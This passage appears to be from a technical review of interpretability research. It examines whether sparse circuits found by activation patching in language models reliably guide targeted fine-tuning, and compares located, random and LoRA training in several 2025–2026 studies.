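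This study also used the word "neuron" broadly, to mean any coordinate of an activation, including those of the residual stream and of the MLP block's output, which have no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with neurons in the strict sense, measured after the nonlinear function and before the MLP block combines them into its output. For each kind of sentence, they selected neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others.

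The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those made from coordinates of the MLP output, even though both describe the same block, one step apart. When Arora and colleagues estimated the scores with integrated gradients, the circuits were still somewhat larger than those made from autoencoder features. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number during the backward pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and averaging them out removed nearly all of the behaviour.

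Much of features' apparent advantage over neurons may therefore come from where earlier researchers measured the neurons and how they estimated the scores. The main test covers only four kinds of templated sentence and one set of autoencoders, but Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models with a second set. A better autoencoder might still do better. The 200 neurons also do not perform the task alone, because the test replaced only the other MLP neurons' activations with averages and left the attention heads intact.

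Templates also make the neurons that matter look more consistent across prompts. Using more varied tasks, Li and Subramani found that the neurons shared across prompts made up only about 4% of those that mattered on any one prompt.

A circuit may be sparse if we count its neurons but not if we count its connections, because a small set of neurons can have many connections. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and scored the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

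In another experiment, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the total logit of the top five answers. The researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

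Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 had a similar effect across 50 such questions, and could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of them. This makes the neuron a good place to control the answer, although many others take part in finding it.

### Eliciting a task with 64 numbers

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of numbers that could make a model perform a task it had not been asked to do. Their 12 tasks included translating a word into French and picking the fruit from a list of three words. Given only a word and no examples, the models usually failed. The method works as follows:

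1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten worked examples and on 100 without examples, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. For each number in these outputs, compute the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.
3. Use gradients to estimate how much adding each difference would help, and select the best 64.
4. Repeatedly adjust which numbers are in the set and how strongly to change each one, for up to 50 steps.
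5. Add the final changes to the model's activations on new prompts without examples.

The table shows accuracy on words left out of the search. The ranges cover the averages for three models and two groups of tasks.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 28% |
| 64 numbers, selected by individual estimates | 53% to 74% |
| 64 numbers, after repeated adjustment | 86% to 98% |

Some tasks needed only 4 to 32 numbers. The large gain from adjustment is further evidence that individual scores predict joint effects poorly, although part of the gain comes from giving each number its own strength.

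Making a model perform a task by intervening in a few places does not show that the task normally runs there, because the rest of the model is still working, as in any restoring patch. A signal meaning "translate into French" could enter at many points, and other components would then retrieve the French word. The 64 numbers would be enough to start the task even if the knowledge of French were spread over thousands of neurons.

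The location of the 64 numbers is also not unique. When Ernst and colleagues restricted the search to a single layer a third of the way through the model, 64 numbers there were still effective. Spreading the numbers across layers clearly helped only for smaller sets. If quite different sets can start the same task, finding one of them is only weak evidence of which one the model normally uses.

Testing this requires the reverse experiment. A researcher would give the model ten worked examples, set the same 64 numbers to the values they take without examples, and see whether accuracy falls further than it does with 64 randomly chosen numbers. If the model still translated correctly, it would have another way to produce the answer.

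In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used sets of 256 numbers to make the model's writing express particular concepts, but the sets were only partly specific to those concepts. Across 150 concepts, 81 numbers each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so almost a third of a typical set seems to serve text generation in general. The remaining numbers were more informative about the concept, because concepts with similar meanings tended to have similar sets.

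Ernst and colleagues call these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of a head's output, and no nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A developer could rotate the coordinates within a head and adjust the head's weights to compensate. Repeating the search after a random rotation would show whether the original axes matter or 64 numbers on almost any axes would work.

### Subspaces learned without a task

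Huang and Hahn learn a rotation of GPT-2 small's residual stream and then divide the rotated stream into subspaces, rather than using the model's own axes. If a subspace holds one kind of information, such as the previous word, many texts will have nearly the same value there, so each activation will have a close neighbour. Close neighbours will be harder to find in a subspace that mixes two kinds of information, because they have to match on both.

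The procedure starts with subspaces of 32 dimensions. It adjusts the rotation to shorten the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. At intervals, it estimates how much information each pair of subspaces shares and merges pairs that share too much. It stops when no such pair remains. Training uses ordinary text and does not measure patching effects.

One of the five tests examines how GPT-2 tracks the previous word in the IOI task. The first three comparisons in the table use the same subspace sizes as the learned partition but different axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses axes by how much the activations vary along them. The last comparison groups similar autoencoder features into subspaces.

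| Axes | Gini, previous word | Gini, position of the repeated name | Gini, repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| PCA, better of two versions | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Grouped autoencoder features | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Learned subspaces | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The concentration score of 0.89 is close to the maximum of 0.91 for 11 subspaces. Patching one learned subspace of 64 dimensions lowered the logit difference by 3.60, while the next largest effect was 0.03. On the original axes, patching a block never lowered it by more than 0.39. The model, layer and prompts were the same, so the rotation alone explains why the effect was concentrated in one subspace but spread out on the original axes.

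In the other two tests shown, both at layer 8, the learned subspaces had smaller effects than the grouped features. When each effect is divided by the size of its subspace, the learned subspaces score higher in both tests, at 0.70 against 0.39 for the position and 0.55 against 0.31 for the name. Some of the grouped features' advantage therefore came from large subspaces having large effects.

Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests that they report, which could inflate their average of 0.71. This matters less because 22 of the 24 settings beat the best alternative, which averaged 0.56 and was itself the best of several versions. The choice of training text is a more serious concern, because most of the lead disappeared when they used text similar to GPT-2's own training data. The six settings they tried with that text averaged between 0.54 and 0.61.

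### Models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that fewer parts take part in each computation. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave every attention link an on-off gate. A link here is one token attending to another through one head. They then trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further to

minimise the expected number of open links, subject to prediction loss ≤ a chosen limit

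The limit was slightly above the original loss. Training increased the pressure to close links while the loss was below the limit and reduced it when the loss rose above it. GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its links active, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44% active, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

Circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. When copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the logit difference, while the sparse version needed 9. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The much larger reduction in links is unsurprising because the training penalised links.

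These circuits come from a retrained model, so they show that GPT-2 can copy letters with 9 heads after its weights have changed. The 61 heads describe the original model better. The experiment does show that a model can adapt to losing most of its attention links with little effect on average loss. Ablating the same 9 heads in the original GPT-2, with 9 random heads as a control, would test whether retraining kept an existing mechanism or created a new one.

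This distinction may not matter to a developer who can retrain the whole model first, since they would then fine-tune the sparse version. But retraining every weight uses up much of the computation that sparse localisation was meant to save. For OLMo, Draye and colleagues reduced this computation by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

### The objection that sparse axes make the result circular

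If researchers choose axes that make effects sparse, finding sparse effects on those axes may not be evidence of anything about the model. In the extreme case, a researcher can take any single pair of prompts and point one axis along the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. The two runs then differ only on that axis, so it gets the entire score, and the Gini coefficient takes its maximum value whatever the model does.

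Autoencoder features have a milder version of the problem. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active in the clean run and 50 in the corrupted run. Patching a feature that is inactive in both changes nothing, so at most 100 features can have a score above zero. The Gini coefficient is then at least 0.994, whichever features matter. The number of features needed to preserve the behaviour is more informative, because the autoencoder's training does not fix it in advance.

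The main reply to the objection is to test on new prompts. An axis fitted to one pair of prompts will usually fail on others unless the model uses that direction consistently. The neuron and feature circuits for subject-verb agreement passed this test, as did the sets of 64 numbers. The test is harder for Huang and Hahn's partition, which was trained without the task or any patching.

Interventions provide a second check, but patching along a learned direction can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. The x coordinate varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, while y is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Replacing the whole clean activation with the corrupted one doesn't change the output. Replacing only its component along the diagonal x = y moves it to (0, −1). This changes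 the output, so the diagonal looks important, but only because y now has a value it never takes in normal use.

Huang and Hahn reply that their method should avoid such diagonals because it tries to make subspaces independent, and in this example the coordinates along the two diagonals always rise and fall together. They also looked at which texts gave similar values in a subspace. In the subspace with the effect of 3.60, these texts mostly had the same previous word, as expected if the subspace holds information about that word.

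None of these tests shows that the chosen axes are the only good ones. A claim of sparse localisation is therefore safest when the paper names its axes and reports the same measure for a random rotation, as Huang and Hahn do. If the random axes give a similar value, the sparsity is not specific to the chosen axes.

### Counts and fractions

With finer components, almost any result looks sparse when expressed as a fraction of the total. The table compares this section's results with the IOI head circuit.

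| Result | Count | Total | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small | 26 heads | 144 | 18% |
| Copying letters in GPT-2 | 61 heads | 144 | 42% |
| Copying letters after sparse training | 9 heads | 144 | 6% |
| Subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B | At most about 200 MLP neurons | 458,752 | 0.04% |
| Eliciting a task in Qwen3-8B | 64 head coordinates | 147,456 | 0.04% |
| Eliciting a task in Gemma 3 4B | 64 head coordinates | 69,632 | 0.09% |

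A neuron in the agreement circuit is counted separately at each token position, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. The fractions in the two results for eliciting a task differ only because Qwen has more coordinates.

A tiny fraction of a model's components can also be a large number of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.01% of the MLP neurons is 46, but in the 70-billion-parameter version it is 229. The difference is larger for sparse attention. The texts used for GPT-2 had 64 tokens, which gives each head 2,080 possible links, so 0.22% is about 5 per head. OLMo's texts had 512 tokens and 131,328 possible links per head, so 0.44% is about 580.

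For fine-tuning, the number of weights is a more useful count. Each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights of its own, so 200 neurons have about 2.5 million, or 0.03% of the model's weights. An autoencoder feature or a learned subspace is a direction in the activations and has no such set of weights. Many heads and neurons may contribute to it, so a developer who finds one still has to work out which weights to train.

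## Does concentration tell you where to fine-tune?

Mechanism-targeted fine-tuning means locating the components behind a behaviour, training only those and freezing the rest. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The patch scores are concentrated in a few components.
2. Those components carry out the behaviour.
3. They continue to carry it out while training changes the model.
4. Training only them works better than training another set of the same size.

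Developers mainly need to know whether training the located components works better than training an equally small alternative. If it does, the method is useful even if nobody fully understands the mechanism; otherwise, even a correct account of the mechanism doesn't help them choose which weights to train.

A comparison with full fine-tuning can't show whether concentration tells you where to fine-tune, because training any small part of a model, even a random tenth of its components, has two advantages over training all of it. It saves memory, because the usual training algorithms store extra numbers for every weight they change, and it limits side effects, because it leaves most of the weights unchanged.

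### Concentration across layers

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, the researchers fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated a score for every connection in the fine-tuned models, kept the top 400, added up the scores in each layer and computed the normalised entropy across layers. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 16-layer model, these would correspond to about 3 and 8 equally important layers, so the scores were moderately concentrated at best.

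They did the same calculation for how much fine-tuning changed each layer's attention patterns. The entropy was consistently higher, so they conclude that the important components are highly localised compared with the changes.

Part of this difference may come from the cut-off at 400 connections. Suppose half of the total score comes from strong connections, split evenly between two of 16 layers, and the other half comes from thousands of weak connections spread evenly over all 16. Counting only the strong connections gives a normalised entropy of 0.25, while counting all of them gives 0.80. The measure of attention change had no such cut-off, because it averaged over all the heads in each layer.

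### The top connections and other tasks

The same study tested whether the top 400 connections matter. With all the other connections set to zero, the models kept at least 90% of their performance. Replacing the signals on the top 400 with those from a corrupted run cut performance by 79% to 86%, but doing this to 400 random connections also cut it by 44% to 67%. The loss was larger for the top connections in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 13 to 38 percentage points. This is good evidence that they are more important than most, although much of the roughly 80% loss would also have occurred with random connections.

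The top connections also served other tasks. In the three smaller models, the lists for two unlike tasks, such as translation and sentiment classification, shared 20% to 43% of their connections. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the model worse at the other, and the damage tended to be greater when the overlap was larger.

To test whether the shared components caused the damage, the researchers froze them and trained everything else. In all nine cases, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not compare this with freezing the same number of other components, so some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights.

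Overlap did not always predict how fine-tuning on one task would affect another. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on one set of questions made it 88% worse at one translation task, although the two lists shared only 3.5% of their connections. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on Yelp reviews improved sentiment classification of film reviews by 52%, with an overlap of 40%. Shared components can therefore help when two tasks use them in the same way. If the freezing result holds up against a random control, patch scores may be at least as useful for deciding what to freeze as for deciding what to train.

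### Circuits that move during training

Patch scores describe the model before training, but the developer wants to know which components the model will use afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and located the circuit again at regular intervals. Their components were single weight matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices of each head and two matrices from each MLP block. They used two measures:

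- Circuit distance adds up how much the effect of every connection has changed since before training.
- Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the effects measured on two random samples of the task's examples, both at the same point in training.

The distance grew on every task, including tasks the model could already do. In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained only on examples it already answered correctly. The distance for attention matrices was still 0.80 to 1.06 in the study's units, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks on which the model had started below 40% accuracy. Accuracy on the mastered examples fell by 3 to 7 points, so the ability had not simply moved elsewhere intact.

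Attention matrices usually changed more than MLP matrices. On arithmetic, the distances were 1.67 for attention and 0.67 for MLP. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but when the task was to choose "he" or "she", the MLP matrices changed slightly more (0.95 against 0.89).

Some of the distance could be noise. If each connection's effect has a standard error of σ, two independent measurements of an unchanged model will differ by about 1.13σ per connection on average, and these differences add up over thousands of connections. The stability measure suggests that the noise was considerable. Stability was only 0.45 for attention on arithmetic, which means that two samples of the data ranked the connections quite differently even though the model had not changed. Each sample contained a fifth of the data, so measurements on the full dataset would be less noisy.

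The reported distance before training is exactly 0 because it compares the first measurement with itself, so a noise floor would appear only after training begins. In one run on induction, the distance was 1.25 after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and 1.35 after the tenth. Either a rapid real change followed by little further movement or a large noise floor could produce this pattern. Measuring the distance between two samples from the untrained model would distinguish the two explanations.

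A further experiment gives better evidence that the circuit really moves. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the result, and used that circuit to choose which components of the starting model to train. Accuracy was substantially higher than with the circuit found before fine-tuning. This isn't a practical method, since it requires the full fine-tuning that the developer wanted to avoid, but it suggests that a list of components made before training leaves out some that become important later.

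The *Decoupling* study also found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not those with the highest attribution scores. This is weaker evidence that the important connections moved between layers, because the study scored connections only after fine-tuning, and the important ones may have been in the same layers all along. Attention in a late layer can also change a lot because an earlier layer now sends it different input, even if training barely changed the late layer's weights.

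### Favourable results

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, report some of the most encouraging results for targeted training. They wanted to improve models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Their method has three steps:

1. For each problem, generate one correct and one incorrect solution. Find the token at which the incorrect solution goes wrong, meaning that the model would still reach the right answer without it but not with it. If the model normally fails, find the token that puts it on the right path instead.
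2. Give every MLP neuron and every query, key and value head a switch that doubles its output. Adjust the switches to favour the right token over the wrong one at this point, with a penalty for each switch that is on.
3. Train only the components whose switches ended up on, for up to 50 steps, to raise the logit of the right token relative to the wrong one.

They also ran the last step on all the components. Separately, they fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

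| Model | Components selected | Training only these | Training all | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Training only the selected components made no clear difference to accuracy compared with training all components. It was better in two models and worse in the other two. The differences were 0.2 to 1.2 points, while the standard deviations across three random seeds were 0.5 to 1.5 points.

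Finding the decisive token increased the gain from training the selected components. When the researchers instead used the first token where the two solutions differed, which is often only a change of punctuation, the gain fell from 11.4 to 2.9 points in Gemma-2-2B and from 7.4 to 4.1 in Gemma-2-9B. Much of the method's success therefore comes from choosing where in the text to apply the training signal rather than which components to train.

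The comparison with LoRA doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of components either. LoRA was trained on the ordinary training set rather than on the decisive tokens, and its figures are the best test results from eight learning rates.

Selecting components could still be worthwhile if it caused fewer side effects. On four measures of general ability, the largest drop was 0.6 points whether Prakash and colleagues trained the selected components or all of them. With the simpler way of choosing the token, selection did help in Gemma-2-9B, where the score on a trivia test fell by 4.0 points after training all the components and by 0.4 after training the selected ones. They did not train a random set of the same size, so this benefit could come from training fewer components rather than from training these particular ones.

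The small percentages also understate how much of the model was selected, because they count components rather than weights. Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons but only 208 query heads, so neurons make up nearly all of the components. The selected 1.59% included an average of 180 query heads, or 87% of them. The selected components hold roughly 210 million weights, about 8% of the model. LoRA at this study's settings would train about 21 million weights, and it improved this model more than training the selected components did.

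LoFiT, a 2024 method from Yin, Ye and Durrett, selects 3% to 10% of a model's attention heads and trains a vector to add to the output of each. It performed about as well as LoRA with far fewer trained parameters, and heads selected for a task could work better than heads selected for a different one. These comparisons are closer to the one a developer needs. But LoFiT selects heads through a first round of training rather than by patching, so it doesn't test whether patch scores would have found the same heads.

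Work from 2026 on low-resource languages, which have little training text, used circuits to choose about 2.4% of a model's parameters for fine-tuning. The low percentage shows that fine-tuning a small share of the parameters can be enough, but knowing whether the choice of parameters mattered requires a comparison with fine-tuning a random 2.4%.

In an informal experiment on a model with 67 million parameters, training a single number attached to one learned component of the weights destroyed the model's ability in German. Breaking one step is enough to destroy an ability, as with the AND gates and chains discussed earlier, but teaching a new ability may require changes to many steps.

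### Located components against random ones

Doubts about using patch scores to choose where to fine-tune go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studied edits to single facts. It compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer changed the fact. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Apparently, a model can use one layer to recall a fact even when the fact is easy to overwrite by editing another.

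*Navigating by Old Maps* makes the corresponding test for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on five tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and true-or-false logic, while also training it to keep its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They compared three ways of doing this:

- training all the components;
- training the 800 components of the task's original circuit;
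- training 800 random components, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices.

Training the located components gave clearly better accuracy than training everything, but no substantial advantage over training the random ones. The first comparison alone would have suggested that localisation worked. The researchers suggest that accuracy improved because training fewer parameters made the task easier to optimise.

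Several details weaken the negative result as well. The circuits had 800 components, about a fifth of the total by the paper's count, so the two sets would share many components by chance. In the detailed arithmetic results, the models scored only 24% to 27% on OpenBookQA, about what guessing among its four possible answers would give, so those scores can't show whether one set of components preserves other abilities better. According to the text, accuracy on arithmetic never rose above its starting point, but one table lists a gain of 33 points for full fine-tuning.

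The researchers then varied the size of the circuit from 500 to 4,000 components and concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 worked best. They acknowledge that a circuit this large, nearly 80% of the model's components, would hardly be localised. But arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% at every size, for both located and random components, and differences this small are weak evidence that any size is best.

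The method used to locate components mattered more for choosing "he" or "she" than for arithmetic. On the pronoun task, accuracy was 91% with circuits found by attribution patching, 88% with a greedy search and 84% with a method that learns which connections to remove. On arithmetic, the three methods were within 3 points of each other, and attribution patching came second. A negative result for one localisation method therefore does not rule out a benefit from another.

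### Whether knowledge differs from skills

Many earlier studies found that located components did work better than random ones, especially for editing facts and for unlearning (training a model to lose an ability). Chen and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing knowledge from skills. They associate knowledge mainly with MLP blocks, whose role changes little during training, so the original circuit would remain a good guide. Skills such as induction depend more on attention heads, which change more.

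They tested this by making Mistral-7B unlearn either induction or the biology knowledge in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The forgetting score is the share of wrong answers on the unlearned task, and the retention score is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Trained components | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
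| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Located components beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting biology and by 0.3 points on forgetting induction. The proposed split between knowledge and skills therefore depends on a difference of 1.7 points.

A 2-point difference is too small to support the claim. With 1,000 test questions, each biology score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone, and training adds further variation. The researchers used five random seeds and say the results fell in a narrow interval, but they do not give its width. In a related run on induction, accuracy went from 79% to 66% to 88% in three consecutive epochs, so the choice of when to stop training can change accuracy by far more than 2 points.

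A real advantage for located components would also be hard to see on either forgetting test, because the random components left little room for improvement. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets a forgetting score of about 0.75, and the random components already reached 0.716. On induction, they reached 0.952 out of 1.

Even if the gaps were larger, one knowledge task and one skill task could not establish a general rule, because the two also differ in difficulty, answer format and starting accuracy. The explanation is still plausible, because it fits the larger movement in attention on most tasks and would be consistent with Bair and colleagues' finding that ablating five heads failed to damage hazardous knowledge. A proper test would need several tasks of each kind, matched for starting accuracy, with results for every seed.

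### Predicting the components that training will use

If circuits move during training, a developer could try to predict where they will end up. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a way to do this in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, a reply to *Navigating by Old Maps*, which all three also worked on. They argue that patching is least useful where fine-tuning is most needed, because a model that can't do a task has no mechanism for patching to locate.

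The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model very lightly, for one epoch on 1% of the training data at 1% of the usual learning rate.
2. Record the resulting change in the weights, Δθ, as the direction in which training will probably go.
3. Estimate how each component's score changes as the weights move in this direction, and extrapolate to a change K times as large.
4. Repeat this for ten values of K and average the predicted scores.

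The formula for one value of K is

predicted score = current score + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

θ stands for the current weights and S for the rate at which the component's score changes with them. The formula averages the rates at the start and end of the predicted path. Suppose a component scores 0.1 now, and its score would rise by 0.2 at the starting rate and by 0.4 at the final rate. The average rise is 0.3, so the predicted score is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The prediction assumes that training continues in roughly the same direction.

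The researchers used the predicted scores in two fine-tuning methods. The first trains the top 20% of individual weights, or 1.4 billion of Mistral-7B's 7 billion. The second uses LoRA on every component but gives the important ones larger added matrices. The table shows accuracy on true-or-false logic and arithmetic.

| Basis for selection | Top 20%: logic | Top 20%: arithmetic | LoRA: logic | LoRA: arithmetic |
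|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Scores before training | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Scores after light fine-tuning | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Predicted scores | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On arithmetic, scores from before training beat random selection by 12 points for individual weights and by 7 for LoRA, a better result for ordinary localisation than in the earlier study. On logic, the scores did not help, and for individual weights they did slightly worse than random. On sentence-understanding tasks, they did half a point better than random for individual weights and half a point worse for LoRA.

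Most of the improvement comes from the light fine-tuning rather than the extrapolation. With LoRA, using scores measured after light fine-tuning already gave 99.6% accuracy on arithmetic. The extrapolation helped more on harder problems, with up to seven digits or six steps, where accuracy fell sharply without it. For an easy task, a developer could skip the extrapolation and just patch the lightly fine-tuned model.

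The size of these gains depends on a suspiciously weak baseline. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so guessing gives 14.3%, and full fine-tuning reached only 15.7%. If a 7-billion-parameter model learns nothing from thousands of short multiple-choice examples, the training settings are probably unsuitable. Every method used the same learning rate and number of epochs. Training a random 20% of the weights raised accuracy to 43.8%, and a better learning rate might have helped full fine-tuning just as much. The advantage over random selection could also shrink if the settings were chosen separately for each method.

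The results for understanding sentences are also exactly 10 points higher in one table than in another for the same method, with no explanation. All the tasks have one-token answers, so the results may not carry over to models that write long solutions. Still, the 55-point gap between predicted and random selection on arithmetic is the strongest evidence here that the choice of weights can matter, and it is worth replicating independently with properly tuned baselines.

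### Cheap fine-tuning when the scores are diffuse

A developer who finds diffuse scores can still fine-tune cheaply. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes an existing weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W. The developer trains only A and B. This can effectively change every weight in W, but the changes are limited to combinations of eight patterns.

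LoRA trains few parameters because it restricts weight updates to low rank rather than to particular parts of the model. Patch scores measure how many components contribute to a behaviour, not how many parameters must be trained to change it.

Suppose 100 heads in Llama-3.1-8B each add 0.04 to a logit difference of 4. Their scores are equal, and training just their query and output matrices would involve more than 100 million weights. But if the heads all write to the residual stream along the same direction, a rank-1 change to the matrix that turns the final stream into logits can cancel all 100 contributions. That change takes about 132,000 numbers, one for each of the 128,256 vocabulary tokens and one for each of the 4,096 dimensions of the stream.

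LoRA's results in the fine-tuning studies are consistent with this. In Gemma-2-2B, LoRA improved accuracy on maths problems more than training the located components did, with about a tenth as many trained weights. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, LoRA with randomly assigned ranks reached 99.6% on logic. The best earlier method in that comparison on logic and arithmetic also combined circuits with LoRA, and the researchers suggest that much of their own LoRA version's advantage may come from how well LoRA suits narrow tasks.

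Efficient training isn't necessarily specific, however. In the example of the 100 heads, the change would also affect any other behaviour that uses the same direction. LoRA is also sensitive to its settings. Prakash and colleagues found that it raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on maths problems from 73.9% to 74.6% at the best learning rate but lowered it to 44.2% at the highest.

Concentrated scores could still be useful if they identified a set of components that a developer could fine-tune to change the behaviour with less damage to everything else. To show this, the developer would have to tune the learning rate separately for each method and find that training the located set works better than both training a random set of the same size and using LoRA with a similar number of trained weights.

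## Deciding whether to go ahead: a worked case

Comparing located heads with the alternatives takes dozens of training runs. A developer can often rule the idea out with far less compute, using tests that only require running the model on prompts. The table lists these tests for a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each test uses the results of earlier ones, and from the second test on, the compute required mostly rises.

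| Step | Cost | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable scores | About 5,400 forward passes | Two halves of the prompts give different top heads |
| 2. Concentration above its null | No new passes | The Gini coefficient falls within the range of the null lists |
| 3. Joint ablation | 2,300 forward passes | The top 20 heads remove less than 80% of the behaviour, or random sets do similar damage |
| 4. Specificity | 30,000 forward passes | Any other task loses more than 1 point of accuracy |
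| 5. Training pilot | 112 training runs | The located heads don't clearly beat random heads |

The thresholds are matters of judgement, and the developer should fix them before seeing any results.

For step 1, attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 400 forward passes. Checking the accuracy of the estimates by patching 50 randomly chosen heads exactly on the same pairs takes another 5,000. If the estimates are poor, scoring all 1,024 heads exactly takes 102,400. If the two halves disagree, doubling the number of prompts once is worth trying before giving up.

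Step 2 needs no extra passes because the developer can build the null lists by shuffling which answer counts as right. Step 3 uses 100 new pairs and takes 200 passes for the clean and corrupted runs, 100 for ablating the top 20 heads, and 2,000 for ablating 20 matched random sets.

Step 4 needs many more questions because it has to detect a small drop in accuracy. With five tasks of 2,000 one-token questions each, it takes 30,000 passes to run the intact model, the model without its top heads and the model without one random set. Suppose the ablation changes whether the answer is right on 3% of questions. The standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.4 points with 2,000 questions and 1.2 points with 200. An error of 1.2 points is too large to support a claim that accuracy on a task fell by less than a point.

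### Two invented behaviours

Suppose a developer wants to change two behaviours of this model. One is naming a country's currency, and the other is answering in the same unit of measurement as the question. Both cases and their figures are invented.

| | Currency | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Average Gini coefficient of the null lists | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Loss from ablating the top 20 heads | 30% | 85% |
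| Loss from ablating 20 matched random heads | 5% | 4% |
| Largest loss on another task | Not tested | Under 1 point |
| Decision | Stop, or look for redundancy | Run the pilot |

Both behaviours pass the first two steps. A developer who chose by the Gini coefficient alone would pick the currency behaviour, but 70% of it survives without its top 20 heads. Those heads matter more than random ones, so the scores are somewhat informative, but they miss most of what sustains the behaviour.

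Before stopping, the developer could use a limited amount of compute to look for backup heads. They could first check for self-repair by repeating the ablation with all later components fixed at their clean values, which takes another 100 passes. They could then build a new set of 20 heads with a greedy search, which takes the equivalent of about 6,000 forward passes with attribution patching or about 2 million with exact patching.

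Suppose the new set removes 41% of the currency behaviour on prompts that the search did not use. This is still far below 80%, so the developer stops and uses LoRA, which doesn't require finding the right heads. If the new set had removed 80% or more, the developer would have gone on to the specificity test.

### The training pilot

The units behaviour goes on to a pilot. The developer wants the model to match the question's units more often and compares four ways of training it:

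- **Full fine-tuning** trains all 8 billion weights.
- **LoRA** adds matrices of rank 8 to every attention and MLP matrix, which gives 20,971,520 trainable numbers.
- **The located set** trains the query and output weights of the top 20 heads. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, this is also exactly 20,971,520 numbers. The keys and values stay frozen because four heads share them.
- **The random set** trains the same weights in 20 other heads, with the same number from each layer. The developer draws a new set for each random seed, so that the results don't depend on one lucky or unlucky draw.

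Each method needs its own learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 studies of LoRA variants in *Learning Rate Matters* and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned ten LoRA methods, the best rates differed by as much as a factor of ten, but peak accuracies were within 1% to 2% of each other.

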